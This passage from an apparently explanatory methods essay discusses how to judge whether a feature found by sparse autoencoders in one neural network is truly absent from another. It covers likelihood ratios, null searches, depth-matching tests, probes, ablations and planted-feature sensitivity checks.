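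The SAE limits how much searching more layers can help. Even with perfect coverage of the layers, the ratio would rise only from 2.0 to 2.2. The assumed 0.7 may also be too generous. Korznikov's team built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained SEAs with the same number of latents. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs found the frequent features and missed nearly all the rare ones. If 0.7 is replaced with 0.43, a miss in all layers favours absence by 1.4 to 1. With 0.09, the ratio is 1.02 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

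Researchers can't measure this probability directly in a real network, because the network's features are unknown. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides larger artificial datasets with correlated, hierarchical features, so researchers can estimate the probability under more realistic conditions.

Latents tend to reappear in nearly every SAE or in almost none, so if one SAE trained on B misses a feature, the others will probably miss it too. Training several SAEs on B therefore helps less than it would if their chances of learning the feature were independent. With three SAEs and an independent 0.7 chance for each, at least one would learn the feature 97 per cent of the time.

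The same probabilities can correct an overall match rate. If a search finds a present feature with probability $q$ and gives an absent one a false match with probability $f$, and a share $m$ of A's latents find a match, the share of features that the networks have in common is about

$$\pi = \frac{m - f}{q - f}$$

In the all-layer search above, $q$ is 0.53 and $f$ is 0.05, so a match rate of 40 per cent would mean that the networks share about 73 per cent of their features. The one-layer search would match only 17 per cent of latents in the same two networks. A retrained copy of A gives an estimate of $q$ if the copy has learned all the same features, and a null search gives a minimum for $f$. Both values should come from latents of similar frequency and complexity.

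### Whether a wide search can fail

These calculations seem to favour searching as widely as possible, but a critic can reply that this protects universality from any evidence against it. If a feature is missing from one layer, a defender of universality tries every layer, then attention and MLP outputs, then combinations of latents, until something matches. The defender treats each miss as a failure of the search, but we learn nothing about networks from a hypothesis that fits every possible result.

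Part of this objection is statistical and can be addressed with a proper null. Every extension of the search raises the chance level, and some raise it much more than adding layers does. Fan and colleagues give an example from genetics in which a method selected 25 of 47,292 measurements from 90 people, and the resulting fit correlated at 0.92 with its target. They point out that this correlation means little until we know how well the best 25 measurements would fit pure noise. For independent variables, their approximation implies that combining the best four latents, instead of using only the best one, roughly doubles the chance correlation. A researcher who extends the search after a miss must therefore rerun the null with the same extension.

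A matching feature at another depth may serve a different function, even if it responds to the same inputs. In GPT-2, Gurnee's team found late neurons that raise the probability of a set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns, and others that lower it. The neurons that lower probabilities typically sit in later layers than those that raise them. A search that ignored depth and effect could match a neuron that raises a word's probability with one that lowers it.

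Gurnee's team also separate several claims that researchers call universality. Two networks may produce the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual components that do the same job. A match at any depth supports the claim that the networks represent the same information. It is weak evidence that they follow the same steps if one network forms the feature early and uses it throughout, while the other forms it just before the output. For the claim about steps, a large shift in depth may count as a real difference, and searching only a narrow range of layers is the right test.

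The matched layers can also provide evidence against universality. Chance matches should fall on layers roughly in proportion to the number of candidates there. In a 24-layer network, about a fifth of them would fall within two layers of any given middle layer. If the networks share features in a similar order, most real matches should fall close to a common curve. A researcher can fit that curve on half of the latents and use it to predict the matched layers of the other half. If the predictions do no better than chance, then either the matches are false or depth in one network has no consistent relation to depth in the other. Pythia's matches in Mamba cluster at equal relative depth, a result that this test could have contradicted.

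### What would count as evidence of absence

Fixing the search in advance prevents a researcher from widening it until something matches, or stopping as soon as nothing does. Before looking at the results, the researcher should write down:

1. the feature, and enough texts on which it is active;
2. the layers and components to search;
3. the matching rule, including whether several latents may count as one counterpart;
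4. the threshold, from a null search of the same size;
5. the number of SAEs and their seeds;
6. the further tests that will follow a miss.

The search also needs a positive control. The feature should reappear in SAEs retrained on A and, if possible, in a retrained copy of A. The search should also find features of similar frequency and complexity in B. If it doesn't, it is too weak to show that anything is absent.

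The next test should avoid B's SAE, since it is the most likely cause of the miss. The researcher can train a linear probe at every layer of B to predict the latent's activation from the residual stream, or fit the vector $v_p$ used earlier to check crosscoder latents that appear exclusive to one network. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe finds a present feature at some layer 95 per cent of the time, and appears to find an absent one 20 per cent of the time because it learns to use related cues. A failure at every layer would then favour absence by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 from the all-layer search. Multiplying the two ratios would overstate the evidence, because unsuitable texts would make both tests fail. Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much of its success comes from the words alone.

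Causal tests can show whether B achieves the same result in another way. The researcher removes the feature from A and records which predictions change. If B makes the same predictions on those texts as the intact A, it must have the relevant information, perhaps spread over several directions or in a form that a linear probe can't read. If B gets those predictions wrong and probes don't find the feature in any layer, it becomes much more plausible that B lacks it. A weaker network may also get them wrong for unrelated reasons, so the researcher should check that B does well on similar texts that don't require the feature.

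The researcher should also remove each near match from B and compare the change in B's predictions with the change in A's when its feature is removed. The comparison should use only the direction of the change, since the same feature may have a larger effect in one network. Other latents that activate with similar frequency and strength should serve as controls. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) includes a control of this kind, setting universal and non-universal neurons to zero and comparing the effects. A candidate is a poor counterpart if it responds to the right inputs but its effect on the output is no closer to that of A's feature than the controls' effects are. Even then, B may still represent the same information for another purpose.

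A researcher can measure the search's sensitivity by planting artificial features in B. This means adding a direction to B's residual stream on chosen tokens, over a typical span of layers, then training new SAEs and repeating the search. If the search recovers 95 per cent of planted features that are active on one token in 10,000 but only 20 per cent of those active on one in a million, a miss is good evidence against a common feature but almost none against a rare one. Both rates probably overstate how well the search finds natural features, which may be harder to detect because they can drift between layers or overlap with related features.
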